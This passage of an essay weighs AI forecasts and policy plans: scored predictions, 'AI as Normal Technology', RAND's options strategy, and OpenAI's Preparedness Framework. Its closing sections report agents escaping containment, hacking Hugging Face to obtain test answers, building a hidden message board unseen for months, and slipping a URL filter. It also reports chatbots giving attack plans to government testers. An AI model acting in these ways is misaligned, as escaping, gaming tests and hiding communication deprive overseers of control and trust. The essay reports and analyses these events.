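5. *Openness helps the inspectors more than the cheats.* Published research exposes dangerous practices, but a secret project can read it too.
6. *The extra years are enough.* Researchers have to learn how to align superintelligence before 2040, or governments have to agree on another delay.

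The third assumption looks especially difficult. Alexander argues that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is behind. That gives China a reason to sign, but the same reasoning could persuade an American president to refuse. To sign, the president would have to believe the second assumption, that winning the race is itself a disaster.

The consequences also depend on which assumption fails. If superintelligence is decades away, the world will have paid for a vast inspection system and may have waited longer for new medicines. If the inspectors can't catch cheating, the result could be worse than having no deal, because the more honest country slows down while the other continues in secret. A register of chips would be useful even without the rest of the plan, since governments need one before they can verify any agreement about AI hardware.

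The deal in the story comes in 2029, but by November 2026 the group expected AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027. It called for AI companies to pause first, with the international agreement to follow. The plan therefore does not depend on the exact date, but faster progress leaves less time to negotiate it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, so a scenario can reach people in power, though neither government has agreed to anything like Plan A.

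### Nearly everyone was too slow

Todd scored the forecasts that various groups had made about AI over 18 months, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who expected their six-month promises to take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

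Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

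The biggest error was about original mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated in a survey when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Forecasters sometimes expected too much. Respondents to a survey about 2025 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would be 88 percent at the end of the year, but it was 81 percent. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions. Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

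Sceptics have no better record. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the predictions of one of the best-known critics of AI. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025. Luu had also examined futurists, including Kurzweil, in 2022 and found that their predictions and reasoning were both generally wrong.

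Todd's results are good evidence against dismissing fast forecasts as hype, but weaker evidence that the fastest forecasts are right about the next 18 months. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. It did, so everyone who had expected a return to the old pace made one mistake that can account for dozens of missed forecasts. If progress slows, the same people may all be wrong in the other direction.

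### Benchmarks, revenue and the rest of society

A benchmark score depends on what an AI system can do in a test, but whether that system changes a hospital also depends on doctors, insurers, courts and patients. A forecaster can be excellent at extending benchmark trends and know very little about how AI will change hospitals.

Revenue is closer to real life, because customers have to find a product worth paying for. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. Even if every dollar spent on AI added five dollars to the economy, that would be less than half of one percent of output. A company could beat its revenue forecast several times over before economists saw much change in growth or employment. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on either, and most forecasters had expected this. Many people who think AI is overrated had expected it too, so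 the lack of an effect so far does not show who will be right later.

Several of the clearest errors in these scenarios concern how people and institutions react. The group's largest error in *AI 2027* was expecting AI to become much more important to people than the survey it used for grading showed. It was also wrong about the Chinese government. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, correctly foresaw export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million. It also emphasized AI propaganda, which an *AI 2027* co-author has since acknowledged was less effective than feared. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds something similar in a well-known 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. Three of the essay's eight major predictions were on track. The only clearly wrong one was that freely available AI models would fade away, which depended on what companies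 and governments chose to release.

This is too small a sample to prove that forecasters are worse at predicting societies than technology, and the export controls are a counterexample. But Plan A depends most on claims about how governments behave under pressure, and the good scores for revenue and mathematics are little evidence for those claims. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because that part is based largely on extending straight lines.

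### Prophecy or science?

The philosopher Karl Popper used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws of development and that anyone who discovers them can foretell humanity's future. He had Marxists in mind, among others. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, argues that believers in the singularity have revived the idea, with exponential curves as the laws. He thinks their predictions are relevant and objects only when people present them as science, especially if they then use them to demand control. He also quotes Popper's observation that prophets run little risk of being exposed, because they can always retreat to a less sweeping claim.

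Another of Popper's arguments applies even more directly to AI. He argued that history depends on what people discover, which nobody can know in advance. *AI 2027* is open to this objection because it sets a breakthrough in March 2027 that lets AI reason in long strings of numbers instead of words. It acknowledges that this may not happen, in which case people could follow the AI's reasoning more easily and the story would be more hopeful. But people can sometimes forecast how fast a field will advance without knowing what researchers will discover. Moore's law held for decades, though chip makers did not know in advance which inventions would keep it going.

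Unlike a law of history, a forecast with a date and a probability can also be publicly scored once the date passes. A law of history is supposed to hold whatever people do, and if the predicted event doesn't come, believers can say that it is merely late. One common score for forecasts is the square of the gap between the probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Todd's 7 percent for the mathematics problem scores (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 30 percent would have scored 0.49. Over many questions, readers can use these scores to judge whose probabilities deserve attention, without a theory of where history is going.

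*AI 2040* is a plan to change the future, so it doesn't treat the future as fixed either. Popper's criticism applies more closely to Vinge's belief that nobody could stop the singularity and to Kurzweil's confidence that a new S-curve will always follow the last.

Perone's criticism still applies to forecasts that nobody can test. A forecast that allows takeoff to go five times faster or slower than expected is hard to prove wrong. The prediction that a race would end in extinction or in permanent rule by a few people can't be tested in time to help anyone. Accurate revenue forecasts don't make that prediction scientific, so people have to judge it on the arguments about AI goals and political power.

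Popper wanted governments to prefer piecemeal reforms, which they can check and correct as they go. Registering chips or publishing safety methods could be reforms of this kind. A treaty that two rivals have to keep until 2040 is a much larger undertaking, even if part of it can be reversed.

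## "AI as Normal Technology": the argument for planning around ordinary disruption

Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a very different account of where AI was heading. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies deeply but left people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted AI treated as a tool that people can and should control, and thought that controlling it required neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their recommendations are close to the piecemeal reforms that Popper preferred.

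### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor separate several things that people often lump together as "AI progress":

1. *Invention:* Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model, that improves what AI can do.
2. *Innovation:* Companies turn the method into products.
3. *Adoption:* People and firms decide to use the products, and learn how.
4. *Adaptation:* Organisations, professions and laws change to make good use of them.

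In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses programming to illustrate the stages. Language models led to AI code editors, which let individuals make simple apps. This may eventually lead to software tailored to each person.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the later stages. Before a hospital can use an AI system that passes a medical exam, someone has to connect it to patient records, doctors have to learn when to trust it, and insurers and courts have to decide who pays for its mistakes.

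Electric motors followed this path. From the 1880s, American factory owners could buy electricity from central stations, but many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The economic historian Paul David found that the big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and redesigned their buildings around the flow of work.

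In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that were not causing the delay. Suppose a court case takes 50 weeks, including two weeks for drafting documents. If AI made drafting instant, the case would be only 4 percent shorter, and the saving would be smaller if both sides responded by filing more documents.

They also warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. But this example also supports the other side. The guide acknowledges that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. OpenAI fixed an awkward menu with one product release, whereas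 courts and drug regulators are much harder to redesign.

### Resilience, and the forecast it rests on

If the effects of AI depend on how people use it, governments can influence those effects at many points after a model is built. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy to aim at resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong and to recover from it. For example, a hospital can keep offline copies of its records and practise working without computers. This is a robust action because it helps after a cyberattack, a flood or a faulty software update, and nobody has to predict which will come first.

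Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience partly because people predict the social effects of technology badly. They point out in their guide that AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which chatbots encourage users' delusions, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened by September 2025. A government that concentrates on preventing the harms it expects may have little capacity left for the others. Nordmann had a similar worry about misallocated attention, but Narayanan and Kapoor also say what governments should do instead. A legal scholar adds in a Jotwell review that their argument doesn't count against laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

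"AI as Normal Technology" opposes drastic measures to prevent superintelligence because, it argues, they would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. For instance, limits on who may build advanced AI could leave a few companies with most of the power and worsen inequality, one of the harms the paper expects from AI as a normal technology.

"AI as Normal Technology" also offers a plan that rests on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription. They predict that, in the median outcome, transformative economic and social effects will take decades. They give no probabilities, which makes their forecast harder to score than those behind *AI 2027*. When the *AI 2027* team asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered "pretty much like the world in 2025", according to the guide. They would not describe 2035 or 2045,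 because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence.

But governments have to choose between policies whose value depends on what happens in those years. Offline records avert much of the loss from a cyberattack, so their r in the formula p × r × L is fairly high, but they would avert almost none of the loss if an AI system seized control of a country. Someone who recommends resilience and rejects costly prevention is therefore assuming that p, the probability of a takeover, is low, or that prevention wouldn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor defend both assumptions, but they don't give a number for p, so readers can't tell how much evidence would change the recommendation.

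### What the authors kept and what they revised

In November 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, another AI policy researcher, announced a non-profit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the central claim that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast AI transforms society, and they still want resilience at the centre of policy.

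Narayanan and Kapoor have changed other parts of their position. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement and saw little need to discuss it, though they admitted in a footnote to the guide that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. They now expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards self-improvement regularly. In 2025 they also wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard. Their 2026 announcement is more cautious and treats alignment as one of a broad set of defences.

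The largest change is in what Kapoor and colleagues ask of institutions. The original essay said that drastic intervention was unnecessary, whereas they now call for "dramatic institutional change". The two positions are compatible, since the first was about restricting AI and the second is about reforming bodies such as courts and drug regulators, but the new programme is much more demanding. They criticise people who point out that clinical trials will slow down AI-designed medicines without asking how to make the trials faster.

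"AI as Normal Technology" argues that society can expect to have time to adapt because institutions are slow. Reforms that succeeded in speeding them up would remove some of the delay, which would weaken the argument somewhat. Regulators could reform selectively, though, speeding up drug trials without relaxing the rules for power stations.

Their own evidence on self-improvement comes from an experiment described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). The researchers gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and the scientists who wrote the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the scientists clearly rejected the agents' papers.

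Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who have already answered a question may undervalue a different approach. Still, the experiment tests whether AI can decide what is worth trying, which most benchmarks leave out. The result is evidence against fully automated research, but a laboratory can still speed up considerably if people choose the ideas and AI does the engineering, as METR found at Anthropic.

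### The figures for capability and use

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that the effects of AI will arrive slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. Both parts of that claim can be compared with figures from 2026.

The most relevant measure of capability is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026 and that two other leading models each scored about 21 percent, so roughly half of the gain since October 2025 came with a single new model.

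The index is much closer to real work than an exam is, because it tests finished projects. But the agent receives a complete brief, so the index leaves out finding a client, working out what the client wants and dealing with colleagues. It also doesn't measure whether anyone would hire the agent. If an agent succeeds 41 percent of the time, a client has to check its work to find the failures.

Use has spread more slowly. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That figure gives every business equal weight, regardless of its size or how much it uses AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), which measures how often people use AI, found that 53 percent of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily.

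This is slow compared with the Remote Labor Index, but not with electric motors. The Census figure was under 4 percent in autumn 2023, though the Bureau has since broadened the question.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported at least some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. The effect could be tiny, and the figure is based on managers' reports rather than audited accounts. It can also miss benefits that don't raise profits. If every accounting firm uses AI to cut its costs by a tenth and competition forces them all to lower their fees by the same amount, clients gain but profits barely move.

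The index counts projects and the surveys count companies or employees, so an "adoption gap" can't be calculated by subtracting one figure from another. McKinsey also published its survey in August, three months before Fable 5.2 came out, so its respondents were using weaker systems. Figures for 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of how quickly companies take up AI that can complete 41 percent of such projects.

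The surveys also can't show why companies have been slow to adopt AI, because the figures fit two explanations. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says he has long argued that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. If that is the main obstacle, adoption could jump as soon as a lab develops those abilities. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, even an AI that learned on the job as well as any employee would have to wait for managers, regulators and courts.

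The original essay made two more specific predictions. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. That prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. In spring 2025 the professionals were far ahead.

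The other prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, so this finding doesn't refute the prediction, but it does make the prediction look much less certain.

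### Harms that don't wait for adoption

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI was normal, and he accepted half of the argument. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he agreed that the effects on work had been slow. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But he thought the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action.

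Thompson's distinction matters because contracts, training and legal advice delay a hospital's use of a new AI system, while a criminal only needs access. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports a test in which investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as attackers and asked four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, for help. All four supplied usable plans for a bombing and for sabotaging the electricity grid, each in less than 12 hours. Attackers would still need materials, skill and the will to act, but those obstacles don't depend on how slowly businesses adopt AI.

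Slow adoption also delays defence. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software in 2026. Software makers' fixes protect only the customers who install them, and an organisation that takes three years to adopt an AI scheduling tool may be just as slow with an AI security tool. So the evidence that supports Narayanan and Kapoor on jobs counts against their policy of resilience, because the same slow institutions have to adopt the defences.

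In their reply to Thompson, they objected that extraordinary interventions tend to restrict activity because of anticipated harm, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. Downes, an education technologist who disagrees with them, quotes these objections on his blog. The first objection would also apply to building codes and drug approval, which are ordinary policy even though they restrict people before anyone is hurt. The third is stronger, because a measure that avoids the usual scrutiny is harder to correct if it is mistaken.

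*AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects at the start don't make AI continuous with past technologies, but that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be correct. Its reason is nearly the opposite of theirs. It argues that because AI is not normal, it would be dangerous for a country to slow its defences while its adversaries speed up.

### Does the speed of AI progress matter?

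Smith wrote in November 2026 that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across was about recursive self-improvement. People argued over whether it was near, and whether companies should slow down or pause to stop it from causing an intelligence explosion. He doubted this was the right discussion, because he expected strongly superhuman AI soon either way.

An AI system that can help someone design a dangerous virus is dangerous from the day it becomes available, whether the previous improvement took two weeks or two years. This holds even if Naam is right that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. A government that watched only for an intelligence explosion might relax because progress was steady, and then be unprepared for that system.

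Smith, like Narayanan and Kapoor, therefore treats self-improvement as less important than most people in the debate do, but for a very different reason. Smith thinks very powerful AI is coming with or without it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so AI can't overcome them by redesigning itself.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his *AI 2027* colleagues reply that a self-improvement loop would probably begin within 2 to 10 years and produce AI capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. The loop could also begin before hospitals or courts adopt AI, because it only requires AI companies to use their own systems, which they already do. The expense of computing power and experiments could still slow it down, but that is a different obstacle from the reluctance of ordinary businesses.

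The best reply to Smith is that speed determines how much time people have to respond. Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace its old software, and the length of the tasks attackers can give AI doubles every four months, roughly the recent rate. When the hospital finishes, attackers can give AI tasks eight times as long as when it started. If the doubling time falls to two months, the tasks are 64 times as long. The hospital does the same work in both cases, but its new defences are far more out of date in the second.

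Faster progress would harm safety research in the same way. If a new generation of AI takes a year, developers can find a fault in one system and correct it before they train the next. If a generation takes a month, the faulty system will be six generations old by the end of a six-month investigation. Resilience depends on learning from failures, so it works less well when the failures change faster than people can study them.

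Smith is right that AI can be dangerous without an intelligence explosion, but it still matters how fast AI advances compared with how fast institutions respond. Self-improving AI could widen that gap, but so could more computing power or slower government decisions. Makrehchi proposes a test based on this comparison. If labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, AI is continuing the pattern of earlier technologies, and if change overwhelms them within months, it probably isn't.

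The employment figures Thompson cited suggest that the labour market was coping in early 2026, but they can't rule out a much faster change later. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, concedes that none of their arguments is decisive. He thinks the best of them show at most that powerful AI will arrive more slowly and unevenly than believers expect, not that it won't arrive. Someone who accepts this can still put resilience first, but has to consider what else to prepare in case the slow forecast is wrong.

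## Plans that keep options open or wait for a warning sign

A government can plan even if it can't tell whether AI will overturn society in three years or in thirty. It can pay for things that will help either way, as the research organisation RAND proposed for the United States in 2026. Or it can promise to act once a particular warning sign appears. OpenAI had made a promise of this kind, and the sign it had specified appeared in the summer of 2026.

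The town with the growing school could build a bigger kitchen, which is a robust action, and also buy the field next door. The field wouldn't help today's pupils, but owning it would let the town add a wing later, which it couldn't do if a developer bought the land first. Economists call this an option, a small payment now for the ability, without the obligation, to do something bigger later. If the extra pupils never come, the town will have tied up money in a field it didn't need, though the option may still have been worth buying.

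### RAND's case for not choosing yet

According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND's main argument for its "Freedom of Action" strategy is that too much about the path to superintelligence is unknown for anyone to pick the best course, so the United States should spend money now to keep its options open. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in government policy on AI.

The strategy rests on five questions that nobody can answer yet:

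1. How close is the point at which AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits?
2. Can people and advanced AI systems coexist in a stable way?
3. Can countries cooperate to hold AI development back?
4. Can a single country build a lead large enough to dictate terms to the others?
5. Can a government use technology controls to stop AI programmes at home or abroad?

Different answers favour different strategies, and RAND describes seven. The last column of the table follows from the five questions.

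| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead in AI and suppress rivals | One country can gain a decisive lead and keep it |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China | Coexistence and cooperation are both possible |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, phased releases, outside evaluation and incident reports | Coexistence is possible and the danger is not too close |
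| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above set thresholds, with verification | The danger is close and countries will cooperate |
| Deterrence | Halt at home, and prevent or if necessary destroy programmes abroad | The danger is close, cooperation fails, and suppression works |
| Continuity of society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements | Everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Let markets and competition produce safety along the way | The danger is distant, or people are worse off without advanced AI |

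A bet on one of these plans can fail in several ways. Co-development, for example, requires both coexistence and cooperation to be possible. If each had a 60 percent chance, independently of the other, the chance of both would be only 36 percent. A wrong choice can also be hard to reverse. A government that has threatened to destroy China's data centres will struggle to persuade China to build superintelligence with it.

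RAND would therefore have the United States spend now in four areas:

- *People and AI:* research on AI safety, tools that help people keep control of their own affairs, ways to share the benefits, better incentives for AI companies, and preparation for disruption.
- *Security:* the means to see what the most advanced systems can do, at home and abroad, and where the computing power is. This part also includes technology for verifying agreements, and officials who know how to regulate AI.
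- *Defence and intelligence agencies:* an overhaul, so that the agencies can both use AI and cope with what it changes.
- *Citizens, companies and government:* better information for decision-makers, helpful uses of AI, public education about it, and "break-glass" plans that officials write in advance and open in a crisis.

Verification technology is the clearest example on this list of a plan that keeps options open. Co-development, a moratorium and the deal between the United States and China in *AI 2040* all depend on it, and engineers would have to start developing it before negotiations begin. If no agreement is ever reached, much of the money will have been wasted. Training officials and the public is closer to a robust action, since AI is already in use. The overhaul of the defence agencies is hard to judge without a cost estimate, and it could easily take longer than the period of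 uncertainty it is meant to cover.

Keeping options open also lets a country drift towards acceleration, because companies go on building while the government prepares for all seven strategies. Clark thinks American policy is already there, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seat belts, headlights or brakes. Some options also expire. The deal that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, for example, is attractive only while neither side knows who will win the race. Freedom of Action therefore needs some rule for when to commit to an option.

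Other RAND researchers give much the same advice. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compared six strategies and ended with several "no-regret steps", another name for robust actions. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want a world in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and they want rival powers to stay stable enough to build that world. These goals resemble the first two parts of Freedom of Action.

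In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options as possible, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. All these researchers publish through one organisation, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent researchers would be.

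RAND has also simulated a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which participants dealt with severe economic disruption caused by AI. Participants identified abilities and playbooks that governments would need to have ready before the crisis began. Such games are an inexpensive way to write an emergency plan, because players notice when they try to use a power or payment system that doesn't exist, but they can't show how likely the crisis is.

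### When waiting beats acting now

Robust actions and cheap options don't need much calculation, but expensive measures do. The usual alternative to taking an expensive measure now is to wait for a warning, and a simple model shows what that choice depends on.

Suppose that preparing costs c and averts a loss of R if the event comes. R is the r × L of the earlier formula, and p is again the probability of the event. The new quantity is s, the probability that a warning arrives early enough to prepare, if the event is coming. The two policies are then worth, on average:

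- *Acting now:* pR − c
- *Waiting:* ps(R − c)

Someone who acts now always pays c, while someone who waits pays it only if the event is coming and the warning arrives in time, which has probability p × s. In that case, the person who waited gains R − c. If no warning comes, they spend nothing and suffer whatever happens.

Suppose R is $50 billion, c is $4 billion, and a warning has a 50% chance of arriving in time. If p is 0.1, acting now is worth 0.1 × 50 − 4, or $1 billion, while waiting is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × (50 − 4), or $2.3 billion, so it is better to wait. If p is 0.3, acting now is worth $11 billion and waiting is worth $6.9 billion, so it is better to act now.

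The two policies are equally good when s = (pR − c) / (p(R − c)). Acting now is better only if s is below that value. The table gives the value for the $4 billion measure and for a $1 billion measure that averts the same loss.

| Probability of the event | Act now at $4 billion if s is below | Act now at $1 billion if s is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Never | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
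| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Two people who put p at 0.1 and 0.3 differ seriously about the future, but they disagree about whether to take the $4 billion measure now only if s lies between 0.22 and 0.80. If s is below that range, timely warnings are so unlikely that both should prepare now, and if it is above, warnings are reliable enough that both should wait. People argue much more about the probability of an intelligence explosion than about how much notice there would be, although either can determine whether to prepare now or wait.

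The model leaves out several things that can change the answer:

Suppose the alarm also goes off half the time when no event is coming. At p = 0.1, these false alarms cost the people who wait another $1.8 billion on average (0.9 × 0.5 × $4 billion). Waiting is then worth only $0.5 billion, so acting now becomes the better choice.

A government could prepare partially by spending $1 billion on monitoring that raises s from 0.5 to 0.8 and delaying its other preparations. At p = 0.1, this is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 46 − 1, or about $2.7 billion, which is more than either acting fully now or only waiting. At p = 0.3, it is worth about $10 billion, a little less than acting now. RAND's proposal to fund better monitoring of the most advanced systems is an example of this approach.

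Emergency preparation may cost far more than c, and some of it may no longer be possible. But early preparation can be out of date when the event comes, as the early worries about gray goo showed.

If a measure's everyday benefits cover its cost even if no singularity occurs, as they may for a hospital's offline records, then acting now is better than waiting, whatever the values of p and s.

The model assumes that everyone who receives a warning in time acts on it. If there is only an even chance that they will, an s of 0.8 is effectively 0.4. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is useful evidence here because the company had written down in advance what it would do.

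### Where to put the trigger

An if-then commitment is worded like the "if and then" arguments Nordmann disliked but has little else in common with them, because nobody acts on the commitment until someone has observed that its condition is met.

Choosing the level that triggers the promise is hard because the town still has to forecast how fast enrolment will grow, even if it doesn't have to forecast when the pupils will come. The town promised to build a new wing if enrolment passed 950. Suppose the school can hold 1,000 pupils and the wing takes two years to build. If enrolment grows by 25 a year, 950 is exactly right. If it grows by 50 a year, the school is full a year before the wing opens, and the trigger should have been 900.

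OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the idea to three dangerous abilities: cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, and helping to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI set two levels for each. For models that reached the High level, it promised adequate safeguards before release. For models that reached the Critical level, it promised them during development as well, whether or not it planned to release the model.

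For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new sort of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. For a Critical model, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

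The framework also sets a threshold for an intelligence explosion. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example) and keeps up that pace for several months. The second test is hard to fake, but it would be met too late to serve as a warning, so only the first could do that. If "several months" means four, developers would have gone through about four generations, or some 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before they had to stop.

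The High level was meant to give early notice of Critical. In cybersecurity it gave about six months' notice. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and by August it had another that might be Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, had described the Critical cyber threshold as sounding "extremely high" about 16 months before OpenAI had a model that might meet it.

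### August: the threshold came before the standard

OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model called Astra for a few days when, on the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

On a plain reading, if Astra was Critical, the framework called for a halt until OpenAI had written a Critical standard. OpenAI instead set stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

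One defence of this is that "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached". The other is that the halt was to last only until OpenAI had *specified* the standards, which a company can do by writing a document, and the new list of controls might count as the start of one. Both are fair readings, which shows how much the text left open to interpretation. The pause on parts of Astra followed a trigger that OpenAI had set in advance, but the company decided at the time how far the pause would go.

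The better-known pause in August was a response to a July incident that did not involve Astra. A group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, adds that the agents had built a hidden message board inside OpenAI that the company failed to notice for months.

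On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI gave both Hugging Face and Astra as reasons for slowing down, but two weeks later it said only that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident. The framework's thresholds measure what a model can do. They don't require a pause when a model has actually escaped, so OpenAI decided on this one at the time. A break-in is arguably a better reason to stop than a test score, so it is odd that the written rules didn't specify a response to one.

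The rules were also behind schedule. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it. OpenAI's trigger, like that of the town with the wing, would have worked if growth had been slower.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the company's first model to get that rating. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. The rule did not clearly apply on any single day, because Astra had only possibly reached the threshold until the announcement, and by then OpenAI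 considered the safeguards sufficient.

That result is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on such rules, but it doesn't mean OpenAI ignored the danger. The company slowed down before it was sure, as a careful person applying a warning sign would. It also committed substantial computing power to the new monitoring, which by its own estimate uses about 20 percent as much as what it monitors.

It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That is a large improvement, and refusals are only one of several layers of protection. But OpenAI gave no pass mark, so readers can't tell whether 91.5 percent was comfortably enough or only just enough. The forum post on the framework had already raised this problem, saying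 it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

### September: a rule for one run, a decision for the rest

On 20 September another agent escaped containment. It was supposed to do a search task using a stored copy of the web, but it used a gap in the filtering of internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. The alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an automatic stop did not work as intended.

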